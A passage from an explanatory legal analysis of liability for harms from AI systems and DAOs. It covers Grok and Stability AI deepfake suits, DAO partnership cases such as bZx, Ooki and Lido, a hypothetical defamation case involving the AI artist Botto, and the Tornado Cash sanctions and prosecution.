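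The plaintiffs rely on a federal trafficking law, state law, and Masha's Law, which lets victims of child sexual abuse material sue. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images with Grok or with apps built on Stability AI's models. If they win on the Stability AI claims, a developer could have to pay for harm caused by apps that strangers built with its weights.

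As of July 2026, the case had only reached the amended complaint, and no court had tested these allegations. xAI's press office did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. KQED reported that the company has asked a court to halt a separate suit over Grok deepfakes.

AI companies may try to invoke Section 230, a federal law that largely protects online services from liability for content that others produce. Two lawyers interviewed for Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* doubted that this would work for Grok, because the company's own tool makes the images. Stability AI could also argue that app makers and their users caused the harm, but this defense is less convincing if Stability AI removed a safeguard knowing its purpose.

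### Contributors whom these rules miss

In the EU, the stroke case is hardest for the man's family when the model is a community fine-tune. The hobbyist, the merger and the repackager are probably not providers under the AI Act or manufacturers under the Product Liability Directive. The base developer has a defense if the dangerous advice came from the hobbyist's data. EU law generally protects a hosting site from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, so the family may have no claim against the site for what happened before anyone complained.

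Lawmakers could put more duties on original developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring these developers to monitor modifications, limit them and cut off customers who break the rules. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers could do all of this, but the developer in the stroke case cannot cut off access to its model.

The family can still sue the hobbyist for negligence. If the hobbyist kept the bad test replies, they would be strong evidence of fault. The family would also have to identify the hobbyist from an online account, prove that the fine-tune caused the dangerous advice, and hope the hobbyist can afford to pay. The merger and the repackager would be harder to sue successfully, since both could say they relied on the hobbyist's page.

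## Apply the legal rules on members of a decentralized organization

If the health chatbot was the subscription service run by a DAO, the man's family may have hundreds of people to sue, whereas they may find nobody worth suing if it was a community fine-tune. Nobody registered the DAO as a company, and American courts have been willing to treat an unregistered DAO as a general partnership or an unincorporated association. Its members may then have to pay its debts with their own money.

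In most US states, people who run a business together without registering it form a general partnership. California's definition covers people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they never meant to become partners. An unincorporated association is defined more loosely, as a group of people who have joined together for a common purpose. The law firm Kramer Levin's *CFTC Asserts DAO Members Are Liable for Actions of the DAO* explains that some states view such an association as simply its members. Those members therefore lack the liability protection that owners of a corporation or a limited liability company (LLC) have.

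General partners are jointly and severally liable for what the partnership owes. A victim can collect the whole sum from any one partner or divide it among several. A partner who pays more than her share can ask the others to reimburse her, which lawyers call contribution. If the others are broke or anonymous, she bears the loss instead of the victim.

### A stolen key at bZx

bZx ran software for lending cryptocurrency and for trading with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, controlled it through a company until August 2021, when they handed it to a DAO whose members held a token called BZRX. On a public call, Kistner said that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

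Three months later, a hacker emailed a bZx developer an infected Word document. The document gave the hacker a private key to users' funds on two of the three blockchains bZx used, and the hacker stole about $55 million. The DAO approved a compensation plan that relied partly on "debt tokens", which it would gradually buy back. The victims said full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen users sued for negligence, having lost between $800 and $450,000 each and $1.7 million altogether.

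In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. On that assumption, the BZRX holders were partners because they could propose and vote on how to run the business and could vote to share out its treasury, much as a company pays dividends.

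The defendants argued that exposing every token holder to unlimited personal liability would be a radical change. Judge Larry Burns replied that the people behind bZx had chosen not to register the DAO as an LLC, and quoted Kistner's remark.

The victims also had to show that the DAO owed them a duty of care, which is difficult in California when the only loss is financial. Burns accepted that it plausibly did, partly because hackers had already attacked bZx three times in 2020. The man who had the stroke should have less trouble showing a duty, because people generally owe a duty not to injure others. A disclaimer on the adviser's website might not defeat his claim. Burns didn't hold bZx's users to its terms of use, because the link was in small type at the bottom of the home page, below at least eighteen other links.

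Burns dismissed the claims against two of the founders' companies because the complaint didn't allege that they had held tokens or helped to run the DAO. He also dismissed the claim against Bean, who was plausibly a partner, because the complaint didn't show enough connection to California. The man's family would likewise need a court with power over each member they sued. Two investors, Hashed and AGE, said they had never held BZRX, but Burns kept them in the case and left the parties to settle that dispute with evidence.

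### Ooki DAO loses by default

Ooki DAO succeeded the bZx DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the founders, Bean and Kistner, and sued Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform without checking customers' identities. Mersinger (2022), who voted against the settlement, writes in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger* that it included a $250,000 penalty.

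Ooki DAO had no address, so the CFTC notified it of the lawsuit through its help chat box and online forum. In December 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Baker McKenzie's *The Ooki DAO Lawsuit* (2023) points out that the ruling settled only the DAO's capacity to be sued and left open whether derivatives law applied to it.

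Nobody appeared in court to argue that question for the DAO. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment, a ruling against a party that doesn't defend itself. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the DAO to stop operating and its website to be taken down. McGinley (2023) notes in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* that the order also covered companies providing the site's hosting or domain name. This matters in practice because such companies have staff and an address.

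The judgment binds the DAO, but it is weak evidence of how a contested case would end. Orrick assumed the CFTC's allegations were true and declined to adopt the agency's proposed findings of fact. Four outside groups filed arguments, but they mostly disputed how the law should classify a DAO and didn't contest what had happened on the platform.

No judge in the Ooki DAO case ordered an individual token holder to pay anything. The National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update* reports that the CFTC stressed it had sued the association and none of its members. Only the founders became personally liable, through a negotiated settlement. Paul Hastings' *Voter Beware* warns that the CFTC left itself room to pursue other voters later.

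### Three investors stay in the Lido case

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO, Lido's governance token, in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss that June. The sum was small, but he sued on behalf of everyone who had acquired LDO since December 2022. He argued that LDO was a security, that Lido DAO should have registered it with the authorities, and that four investment firms had to cover his losses because they were the DAO's partners.

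In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument that Lido DAO was only software and couldn't be sued. A company called Dolphin CL made that argument, and Lido never responded to the lawsuit. According to the complaint, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had more than 70 employees. Judge Vince Chhabria called these "the actions of an entity run by people".

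The investors' better argument was that California law requires every existing partner to consent to a new one, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria answered that this is only a default rule, which partners can change by agreement, even an unspoken one. The people who set up a DAO that others join by buying tokens had plausibly made such an agreement. The partners also didn't need an explicit agreement to share profits, as long as they meant to run a business for profit together.

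The judge then considered each firm separately. Paradigm had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of all the tokens, and a post on Lido's website credited it with contributing research and code. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had paid $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly, which had paid $25 million, was a closer call, but it had used its tokens to vote for selling itself more and said it looked forward to being more active. Robot Ventures had joined other buyers in a purchase of 30 million LDO, and one of its founders had praised Lido. The judge dismissed Robot from the case because Samuels didn't allege that it had done anything in governance, but kept the other three firms as defendants.

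Chhabria decided some points of law, for instance that a partner doesn't need to control the business alone. He left open whether Lido is a partnership and who belongs to it. The evidence might show that only the founders were partners, he wrote, or that everyone who had voted or held any LDO was. Matsumura and Hopkins's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* refers to the court's "findings" that the investors were general partners, but the court made no such findings. The ruling only lets the case proceed and sets no precedent, as a source told DL News.

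Early rulings can still be expensive for defendants. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* argues that defendants who fail to get a class action dismissed often settle because gathering the evidence costs so much. A settlement would compensate people like Samuels without establishing who the partners were, so it is worth checking how one of these cases ended before citing it.

### Who counts as a member

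The bZx ruling, the CFTC's settlement with the founders and the Lido ruling each use a different test. The table's entries for bZx and Lido assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

| What someone did | bZx ruling | CFTC's Ooki settlement | Lido ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held tokens | A partner | Not a member | Buying tokens was not enough to keep Robot in the case |
| Voted | A partner, since voting requires tokens | A member, whatever the vote was about | Evidence of taking part, at least for a large holder |
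| Made a proposal | The right to propose helped make every holder a partner | Not part of the definition | Not decided |
| Posted or spoke in public | Not decided | Not part of the definition | Promises to take part counted against large investors, but Robot's praise did not |

Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) notes that not everyone accepts the broadest test, the one from bZx, under which all token holders can be partners. According to the complaint in the Lido case, people who hold LDO through certain exchanges can't vote on the DAO's proposals. Oddly, the bZx test would seem to make them partners anyway.

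The narrower test has a different weakness, which is that nobody knows where its threshold lies. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, asks how a court should distinguish among token holders when every token carries a vote. Chhabria did not specify a threshold. The measures of voting power used earlier could help, since a delegate who can meet a quorum alone can clearly take part in running the business in a way that someone with three tokens cannot.

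None of the tests was designed for delegation. Suppose the adviser's largest delegate owns no tokens but votes with 42 that belong to other people. Under the bZx test, the 42 owners are partners, but the delegate may not be. The CFTC's definition refers to holders who vote their own tokens, so it might cover neither the delegate nor the owners. The delegate helps to manage the business, as the Lido ruling requires, but could argue that they aren't a co-owner because they have no stake in it. The most powerful voter might therefore avoid liability as a partner, but would remain liable for any negligence of their own.

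A member's personal liability also depends on when she joined. Goldman worries that someone who buys tokens on an exchange could take on unlimited liability for what a DAO did before the purchase. California law offers some protection, because a new partner isn't personally liable for what the partnership owed before she joined. A person who bought the adviser's tokens after the stroke could lose what she paid for them, but her other assets should be safe. A delegate who was a partner on the day of the stroke would still be liable for it, even if she sold every token the next morning.

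Victims may also own tokens. Defendants in both the bZx and Lido cases argued that the people suing them were partners too. Neither judge accepted this on the facts alleged, but a subscriber who owns even a few of the adviser's tokens should expect the same argument, which would be stronger in a court that followed the bZx ruling.

### Does liability punish people for voting?

Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, thought the agency's definition of membership would do harm. She imagined two token holders, only one of whom votes on a matter unrelated to obeying the law. That holder, perhaps without knowing it, becomes personally liable for any violation the DAO commits, while the other does not. Even a person who votes to make the DAO comply with the law takes on this risk, so the safest course is never to vote.

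Under that definition, the delegates who opposed the adviser's new instructions would be members, but a large token holder who ignored the vote would not. A rule that rewards not voting could do serious damage in DAOs where the median turnout is about 4% of the tokens.

The usual reply is that liability falls on people with power. An investor who buys $70 million of tokens and offers to help guide a business is quite different from a citizen casting a ballot. Such an investor can insist on a registered company or insurance before buying, but small holders can't.

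That is a good defense of the Lido ruling, where the judge looked for meaningful participation, but not of the CFTC's definition, under which one vote with one token is enough. The Lido ruling doesn't entirely avoid the problem either. Robot got out of the case because it had no visible role, so a large investor's lawyer could reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is safer. Courts could reduce this incentive by giving more weight to what a holder was able to do. Samuels's own theory supports this approach, since it defined the partners as those with the capacity to participate meaningfully.

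Mersinger would have charged the founders with aiding and abetting the DAO's violations. People are liable for that only if they knew about the wrongful conduct and intentionally helped with it. Belonging to the group is not enough, so most ordinary voters would not be liable.

She also objected that the CFTC had taken its theory from private disputes, including one over a broken leg, and used it to impose government penalties. This objection wouldn't help the adviser's token holders, because a man who sues over a stroke is also bringing a private dispute.

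### What a 1% holder could owe

Suppose someone held 1% of bZx's tokens at the time of the hack, and a court finally decided that every token holder was a partner and that the DAO had been negligent. People used to owning shares might expect that holder to pay at most 1% of the damages.

| Claim | 1% of it | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of the 19 people who sued | $17,000 | $1.7 million |
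| Everything the hacker took | $550,000 | $55 million |

She could ask the other partners for contribution, and Chhabria noted that the investors in Lido could do the same. But she would have to find the other partners first. Suppose she pays the full $1.7 million, identifies people who held another 9% of the tokens, and collects their proportional shares. She gets back $153,000 and bears the remaining $1,547,000 herself.

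The rule looks much fairer from the victims' side. If they could collect only a proportional share from each holder, they would have to trace and sue the owners of thousands of anonymous accounts, and every account they couldn't trace would reduce what they recovered. Someone has to bear that loss, and the victims had no say in how the DAO was organized.

Joint and several liability lets the victim choose whom to sue. Samuels sued investment firms, which is sensible for a claimant who wants to be paid, but the rule would also let him sue a small holder who owns a house, if that holder counted as a partner. The rule is therefore much easier to defend with a narrow test for membership, like the one Samuels proposed, than with the bZx test. The moral rules for dividing blame don't support either figure in the table for a small holder who never heard about the security problem.

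### English law

English partnership law has a similar rule. Under the Partnership Act 1890, people who carry on a business in common with a view of profit are partners, and they are jointly and severally liable for wrongs committed in the ordinary course of that business. The holders who run a subscription health service could well fall under this rule.

English law treats a DAO with no business purpose as an unincorporated association, whose members aren't normally liable for its debts just because they belong to it. A claimant has to sue the people who did or authorized the harmful act, often the committee. The members of a DAO that gives away a free health chatbot may therefore be safer from liability in England than the members of one that charges for it.

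### Legal forms that protect members

DAO members can avoid most of this liability by registering or adopting a suitable legal form before anything goes wrong. Lawyers call such a form a "wrapper". JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions special laws for DAOs in Wyoming and Utah. Wyoming has offered a DAO version of the LLC since 2021 and added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) in 2024. Other DAOs use a foundation (a legal entity that can exist without owners), often in the Cayman Islands.

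| Form | What it requires | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | A filing with the state, an agent there to receive legal papers, and a public identifier for the smart contracts that manage it | It can dissolve if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year |
| Wyoming DUNA | At least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose | It can run a business but can't pay the profits to members as dividends |
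| Cayman foundation company | Directors, a licensed local secretary, and a supervisor if it has no members | Token holders' votes bind the directors only if its rules provide for that |

The adviser's DAO could choose the LLC if its token holders wanted to share the subscription income. A DUNA would suit it only if they were willing to spend that income on the service.

A legal wrapper, such as an LLC, limits liability only for activities carried out through it. Bean and Kistner argued that their LLCs shielded them, but Burns replied that the victims were suing them as partners in the DAO, which was not an LLC. Lido's founders had set up companies to run a website, and the companies' documents disclaimed any control over the DAO. Chhabria therefore didn't accept that these companies stopped the DAO from being a partnership. If the adviser's members register a company that owns the trademark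 while the DAO goes on running the service, the company probably won't stop their DAO from being a partnership either.

Matsumura and Hopkins suggest that token holders could also hold their tokens through their own limited liability company. The company is then the partner, and a victim can usually collect only from the company's assets. They recommend insurance as well, including a policy that their own law firm, Fenwick, developed to cover investors and people who take part in governance.

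When a wrapper limits members' liability, the victim collects from the entity's treasury and any insurance. Suppose a court awards the man $2 million against an LLC that has $300,000 and no insurance. He receives $300,000, and to get more he has to show that an individual was at fault, such as the developer who wrote the new instructions without testing them. Limited liability doesn't protect people from claims over their own negligence. If the DAO had been a partnership, he could have pursued the largest investor for the other $1.7 million.

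## Work through a real case: the AI artist Botto and its token holders

Botto is a computer system that makes pictures and has sold them at auction since October 2021. A DAO called BottoDAO manages it, so it resembles the invented health adviser, but Botto is real and many of its records are public. Estorick, who edits the digital-art magazine Right Click Save, credits Botto's creation to the German artist Mario Klingemann, the teams ElevenYellow and Carbono, and the art collection Colección SOLO.

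### How Botto makes and sells a picture

Botto's software writes prompts and feeds them to image models, which produce up to 70,000 images a week. A "taste model" trained on earlier votes then selects which images people will see, and voters never see the great majority. *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (Yu and Wohl, 2026) puts this shortlist at 350, based on Botto's documentation. *BIP-98* (MannyBotto, 2026), a proposal to the DAO, put the weekly voting pool at over 1,000 and suggested cutting it to 512. The larger number may include images left over from earlier weeks, which can re-enter the pool.

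People vote with points, which they get by staking Botto's governance token, BOTTO (locking it up for a time), by holding certain digital passes, or just by logging in. The image with the most points becomes that week's work, and Botto auctions it on the art site SuperRare as an NFT, a blockchain record of who owns a digital item. The votes also train the taste model and shape later prompts. Yu and Wohl note that the training gives many separate voters more weight than one account with more points, so a rich holder may pick the winner but have little effect on the taste model.

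This goes on for twelve weeks. In the thirteenth, nobody votes, and the taste model searches everything Botto has made for the image most closely related to the previous twelve winners.

Botto's first work sold for about $325,000 and its second for about $430,000, but the latest as of April 2023 sold for just under $14,000, Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2025, token holders approved a revenue split that gives 50% to the treasury, 40% to voters and 10% to people who earn reputation points, according to Botto. The project keeps 85% of the auction price, according to its older documentation. If that still holds, voters would share $4,760 from a $14,000 sale. That is an average of about $32 for 150 people, with more going to those who cast more points.

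### An invented harm, and who contributed to it

The following case is hypothetical, and nothing like it has been reported. One week, the winning image shows a woman, recognizable as the director of a real museum, slipping an envelope of cash into her coat. The published description falsely says she sold places in an exhibition. A collector buys the work, the story spreads, and another museum withdraws its job offer to her.

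Her lawyer could trace the contributors much more easily than the family in the stroke case could. Botto's *Core Contributors* lists 21 "stewards" and two advisers, with their jobs. Klingemann still works on the art engine, the software that makes and ranks the images. Others maintain it, build Botto's memory or prepare the information that its language models read. One adviser founded ElevenYellow. The developers of the image models contributed less directly. According to *Botto*, a profile of the project by the investment firm 1kx, those models have included Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky.

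Voters chose the picture but not its description. Yu and Wohl describe an earlier process in which DAO members also chose the description, from a few options written by a language model, and a person corrected typos. In 2025 the DAO approved Botto's BIP-76, which removed the vote on descriptions and left the choice to software. The description vote was probably the last point at which anyone outside the team would have read the accusation before publication. The investigator needs to find out whether anyone inside the team still read it before it was published.

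The investigator would also want to recount the vote on the picture, leaving out a different large voter each time. Outsiders can't do this, because Botto holds the weekly art votes inside its own app and doesn't open them to inspection. Votes on proposals, by contrast, take place on Snapshot, where anyone can see them.

### Whether BottoDAO can be to blame

BottoDAO is a better candidate for group agency than most online communities. Its mission of helping Botto become a successful artist gives it a goal, and it has a standing procedure for making new plans, which Pettit looks for in a group agent. Members discuss an idea on Discord, moderators review the written proposal, members debate it on the forum for seven days, and token holders then have 72 hours to vote. To pass, a proposal needs a quorum of 500,000 BOTTO and a two-thirds majority.

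Members can raise moral objections before a vote. The proposal template has a "Cons" section where the moderators want differing opinions recorded, so a member who feared that unread descriptions might defame somebody could have said so before the vote on BIP-76. Token holders can also reject a plan. In 2025, 73.8% of the votes went against the plan for Botto's revenue in MannyBotto's *BIP-78*, and a revised version later passed. (The website that displays the first vote labels it "Succeeded" despite the count.) That dispute was about money, so it shows that members can change the DAO's course, but not that they would do so to protect an outsider.

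The weekly art vote is much weaker evidence of a group judgment. Voters choose the picture they prefer, and none of them has to consider whether publishing the winner would hurt someone. BottoDAO may soon give up even that choice. According to MannyBotto's *BIP-96*, token holders agreed in May 2026, with no votes against, to run a test alongside the normal vote in which the software picks the weekly work from the 20 most popular. If they adopt the method permanently, voters will no longer make the final choice of picture, but the DAO will have decided to publish that way.

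BottoDAO also has trouble keeping its decisions consistent. A 2026 proposal would let people combine the votes from all their "Pipes," digital collectibles that carry voting points. The proposal included a warning that large collectors could gain a lot of power, and it listed two safeguards, a staking requirement and a cap on large voters that was up for a separate vote. In Botto's records, the Pipes proposal had 84.4% support, but the cap failed. Much like the invented DAO that dropped both the cautious instructions and the pharmacist, BottoDAO favored a risky change and rejected one of its safeguards.

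BottoDAO can still probably bear some blame for its rules and for the proposals it approved, including the decision to stop reading descriptions, but it is much harder to blame for one week's picture.

### How many people govern

SOLO Contemporary's *Botto* puts the community at more than 5,000 stakeholders. SOLO Contemporary appears to be connected with Colección SOLO, one of the founding parties, so it may have had reason to prefer a high figure. Simon Hudson, who leads BottoDAO, told Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO* that 100 to 200 people typically vote each week. Both numbers could be right if the first counts everyone with some stake, in which case 2–4% of them vote. Even fewer may vote on proposals. According to verox.eth (2024), a change to the holiday schedule in December 2024 drew 34 voters, with an average of about 24,000 BOTTO each.

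These voters have very unequal power. Fortune's *An 'inverse cyborg' named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025) reported that anyone who visits the website can vote, even with no money invested. Such votes have little effect, however. MannyBotto's *BIP-103* gives the basic allowance as 100 points, so 200 visitors with nothing else could give one image 20,000 points between them. Even under the cap that failed, one wallet could have put 100,000 points on a single work, five times as many.

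*BIP-95* (MannyBotto, 2026) argued for the cap because a large enough holder can put every point on one image and "effectively decide the weekly mint" whatever everyone else prefers. BottoDAO's *Townhall #036* had already covered measures against "vote dumping" by large holders. But votes on proposals are also weighted by stake, and in May 2026 the cap lost, with 1.29 million BOTTO for and 2.12 million against (MannyBotto, 2026).

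Rich holders may have voted to keep their own power, and the Snapshot record would show which addresses cast the votes. But small holders also had a decent reason to vote no, because anyone can get around a per-wallet limit by using several wallets.

### Who controls the servers, the models and the ballot

The team has most of the practical control. Botto has been running on Amazon's cloud service, and BottoDAO's *Townhall #065* describes a move to another provider, RunPod, using software packages that could eventually run on a decentralized network. For now, running Botto still depends on someone with a login. The meeting also covered removing the project's "bus factor", its dependence on a few people whose sudden loss would leave nobody able to run it.

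In July 2024, token holders gave up some control over the models by approving verox.eth's *BIP-55* (2024), which lets the Guardian, a role that Klingemann holds, add image models and prompting techniques without a new vote. The models must be open-source, and he can make changes only at the start of a three-month period and must document them. Each new model starts with 15% of the voting pool and drops out if its share is under 5% when the period ends. So if a model he added was unusually good at drawing real people, he chose it, but the DAO gave him the authority to do so and could try to revoke it.

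The taste model produces the ballot for the weekly vote. For proposals, moderators check the text and help set the date. BottoDAO names two moderators as examples, one of whom is Hudson. Moderators can recommend changes, but the written rules don't require the proposer to agree with every point. Many of the 2026 votes were posted by the account MannyBotto, which seems to belong to the contributor who does the project's weekly accounting. He didn't necessarily come up with the ideas he posted, and proposals that reach the ballot can still fail, as the cap did.

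Spending money also requires the team's cooperation. Botto's *Treasury* describes a shared wallet with six keys, all held by team members, any three of whom can move funds. If token holders voted to compensate the museum director, three team members would have to sign the payment.

In BIP-103, from June 2026, Botto's team disclosed that nine collections of passes carrying votes had gone into circulation without the DAO's approval, as had special passes for guest curators. The team asked token holders to approve the nine collections retroactively and promised never to issue passes without approval again. Each pass carried fairly little voting power, and the team deserves credit for publishing the problem. But votes are supposed to be the source of authority in a DAO, and one whose managers can create voters without asking has less control over those managers than its rules suggest.

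### Are the voters just labor and a legal shield?

Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, describes a common charge that DAOs are "decentralization theater", meaning that a vote is open to all but a few large holders decide the result. Critics of Botto go further, arguing that the weekly voters label images for the taste model while insiders and rich holders govern, and that the voters' legal exposure shields the developers.

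The claim about labor is mostly right, because people who rank pictures each week are supplying training data, whatever else they are doing. They are paid, though $32 is not much if they look through several hundred images. A person who labels pictures under rules that others wrote contributes to the system without gaining much control over it, which is what matters for blame.

The claim that small holders act as a shield is weaker. Botto's *Governance*, the project's own account of what members decide, names no registered company or foundation that would limit their liability. If there isn't one, an American court could well treat BottoDAO as a general partnership, since it sells art and shares the proceeds. Small holders therefore bear a risk they may know nothing about. But they are a poor shield for Klingemann, Hudson and the engineers, who remain liable for their own negligence even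 if 150 voters are sued too. A sensible lawyer would sue Klingemann, Hudson and the engineers because they are far easier to find.

"Structurally, the DAO is a plutocratic system," Hudson conceded to Meier. He defends guardianship because people keep asking to prompt Botto directly, which would turn an artist into a tool, and because traders in the DAO may favor quick gains that would ruin the project. This is a reasonable argument for having a guardian, but it also supports blaming the guardian when something happens that he was there to prevent, and Meier describes Klingemann's role as ethical as well as artistic.

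His other remedy is delegation, which token holders approved in June 2026. Under MannyBotto's *BIP-100*, anyone with at least 10,000 BOTTO staked may put voting points into a pool and invite others, such as an art school, to vote with them. The plan was to reach schools in September and add 500 new participants within two months of finishing the first phase. More people would then look at the pictures before one is sold, which might have helped the museum director. Delegation would shift less power than it seems to, because the pool's creator decides who may join, how many points each member gets and how to split the rewards, and can remove members.

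The total market value of blockchain-based AI agents had reached an estimated $8.6 billion by December 2024, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), but a token's price doesn't show whether its holders control the system. Botto's BIP-78 is better evidence, because the vote went against a plan from the people running the system and the plan then changed. Botto's large holders have real power over rules and money, its small holders have very little, and neither group runs the software from day to day.

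### Dividing the blame

The words caused most of the harm to the museum director, so most of the blame belongs to whoever designed and ran the process that published them. Anyone who builds software to describe pictures and lets it publish text unread should expect it to eventually make a false claim about a real person. Someone could easily have read the text before publication, since Botto publishes one work a week and reading a paragraph takes a minute. Klingemann and Hudson share this blame if they knew, or should have known, that nobody was checking.

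BottoDAO deserves a smaller share for approving BIP-76, unless the proposal assured voters that someone would still read the text. The weekly voters deserve almost none, because they picked an image that many people would have taken for satire or an invented face, and the accusation came afterward.

| Who | Share of the blame | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors who built and ran the description process | Most | Less if they had asked for a human check and the DAO refused to pay for one |
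| Klingemann and Hudson | Substantial | More if either saw the text before the sale; less if another contributor had promised to check it |
| BottoDAO as a group | Some | More if a member had warned of this danger before the vote on BIP-76 |
| A holder whose points alone decided the winner | Little | Much more if the holder recognized her and wanted to embarrass her |
| Other weekly voters | Almost none | More for anyone who recognized her, knew how descriptions worked and kept quiet |
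| Image model developers | Almost none | More if they knew the model put real people into pictures unprompted and hid it |
| SuperRare | None at first | Some if it ignored her complaint |

Responsibility would be divided quite differently if the harm lay in the picture itself, for example if it closely copied a living photographer's work. Voters would then have chosen the harmful image, and an experienced collector might have recognized the copy. The developers of the image model would also bear more responsibility if the model had reproduced a photograph from its training data.

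Compensation is simpler than blame because there is a treasury to pay it from. BottoDAO's *Townhall #063* put the team's costs in 2026 at $40,000–45,000 a month and its runway at about 24 months, which suggests reserves of around $1 million. The treasury should pay first, and it could be fair to ask voters who shared in the proceeds of that sale to return them. It is less clear who would order the payment. The team had promised a draft of new governance rules by mid-May that would define who may decide what and set up a council, but BottoDAO's *Townhall #066* reported a delay.

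## Assign responsibility when no one can be found or no one can stop the system

The museum director's lawyer would know whom to write to, because Botto's contributors publish their names. Someone on the team can also log in and shut the software down. Suppose the health adviser's developers had never used their real names. Or suppose everyone knew who they were, but the developers had locked its code before the stroke so that neither they nor the token holders could change it or turn it off. The man's family would face a different obstacle in each case.

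Hu and Rong call the first obstacle an accountability gap, in which nobody can identify a person or body to answer for the system. The second is an incapacitation gap, in which we know who is responsible but acting against that person doesn't stop the system. Either can occur without the other. A court that finds the anonymous developers' server can unplug it without learning their names, but the adviser with well-known developers may keep answering questions after a court jails them.

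### What a rule takes for granted

Most regulation consists of telling someone what to do. Licences, safety tests before release and fines all depend on a person or company that can receive an instruction and carry it out. Hu and Rong list four conditions that this approach presupposes:

- Identifiability: there is a person or organization to instruct, license or punish.
- Detectability: someone can observe whether they comply.
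- Jurisdiction: some authority has legal power over them.
- Responsiveness: they can understand the rule and change what they do, and this changes what the system does.

Pseudonyms undermine the first condition. The second fails if an agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Jurisdiction weakens when people can move, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021. Hu and Rong think the failure of responsiveness is the most fundamental, because even a fully cooperative developer can't help if the system no longer depends on them.

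These conditions can also fail partially. A sealed processor hides how the adviser reached its reply, but the man still has the reply on his phone.

### The mixer that its makers locked

The best-documented incapacitation gap involves Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that doesn't use AI. It is a "mixer", which means it hides where cryptocurrency came from. Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who learns which account is yours can see what you own and whom you pay.

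In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the American appeals judge Willett (2024) explains how the mixer gets around this. You send exactly 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, to a shared pool and keep a secret password. Later you use the password to withdraw 100 ether to a new account. Other people deposit and withdraw the same amount, so an observer can't easily tell which withdrawal is yours, and each extra user makes it harder. One man used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers. North Korean hackers put almost $450 million from a single theft through it, according to a Dutch court's statement, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024).

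The developers, who included Alexey Pertsev, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, put the software on Ethereum in 2019. At first they could update the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, which permanently locked at least twenty smart contracts, including the pools. They then announced a DAO, but its members can vote only on new projects and some optional features, so even a unanimous vote couldn't close a pool.

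### The sanctions and the fall in use

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Its pools kept working, but most people stopped using them.

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, collected every deposit and withdrawal at the official pools on three blockchains up to June 2025. Before the sanctions, the Ethereum pools averaged more than 3,800 deposits and 2,200 withdrawals a week. Within a month of the sanctions, activity on all three blockchains had fallen by more than 90%, and the largest pools were the first to empty.

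Cristodaro and colleagues attribute this to people and companies around the code. Major wallets, the apps people use to hold cryptocurrency, disabled access to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings. Some companies that pass users' requests to the blockchain refused to pass on requests involving Tornado Cash. Influential developers publicly distanced themselves from it, which may have put off newcomers more than any technical block.

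The fall is clearer than its cause. Dutch authorities announced Pertsev's arrest on 12 August, four days after the sanctions, so weekly figures can hardly separate the effects of the two events. Cristodaro and colleagues also had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison, and they couldn't see where the users went instead. A 90% fall in transactions also doesn't mean a 90% fall in money laundering, because a donor with a lawful reason for privacy has more to lose by breaking sanctions than a North Korean hacker does. Willett notes that the sanctions didn't block the hackers from withdrawing their money.

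In November 2024, Willett's court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law let it block foreign "property", and property has to be something a person can own. The court held that nobody could own the locked pools, because nobody could change them, remove them or exclude anyone from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery afterward in their abstract, but their weekly figures show none by June. Three months may have been too short for users to return.

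The ruling creates an awkward incentive for developers to give up control of their systems. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's commentary, points out that many DAOs keep some control over their services, and that the court's reasoning would then seem not to apply. So a team that can still intervene when something goes wrong is easier to sanction than one that has given up that ability.

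### The developers on trial

The Dutch court took nearly the opposite view of giving up control of the software. In May 2024 it sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. It put the amount laundered at $1.2 billion from 36 thefts, or $2.2 billion on a broader measure. Pertsev said that he had never meant to help criminals, that users were responsible for any abuse, and that the design made it impossible for him to prevent it. The court replied that the software worked the way he and his co-founders had built it, and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built that in.

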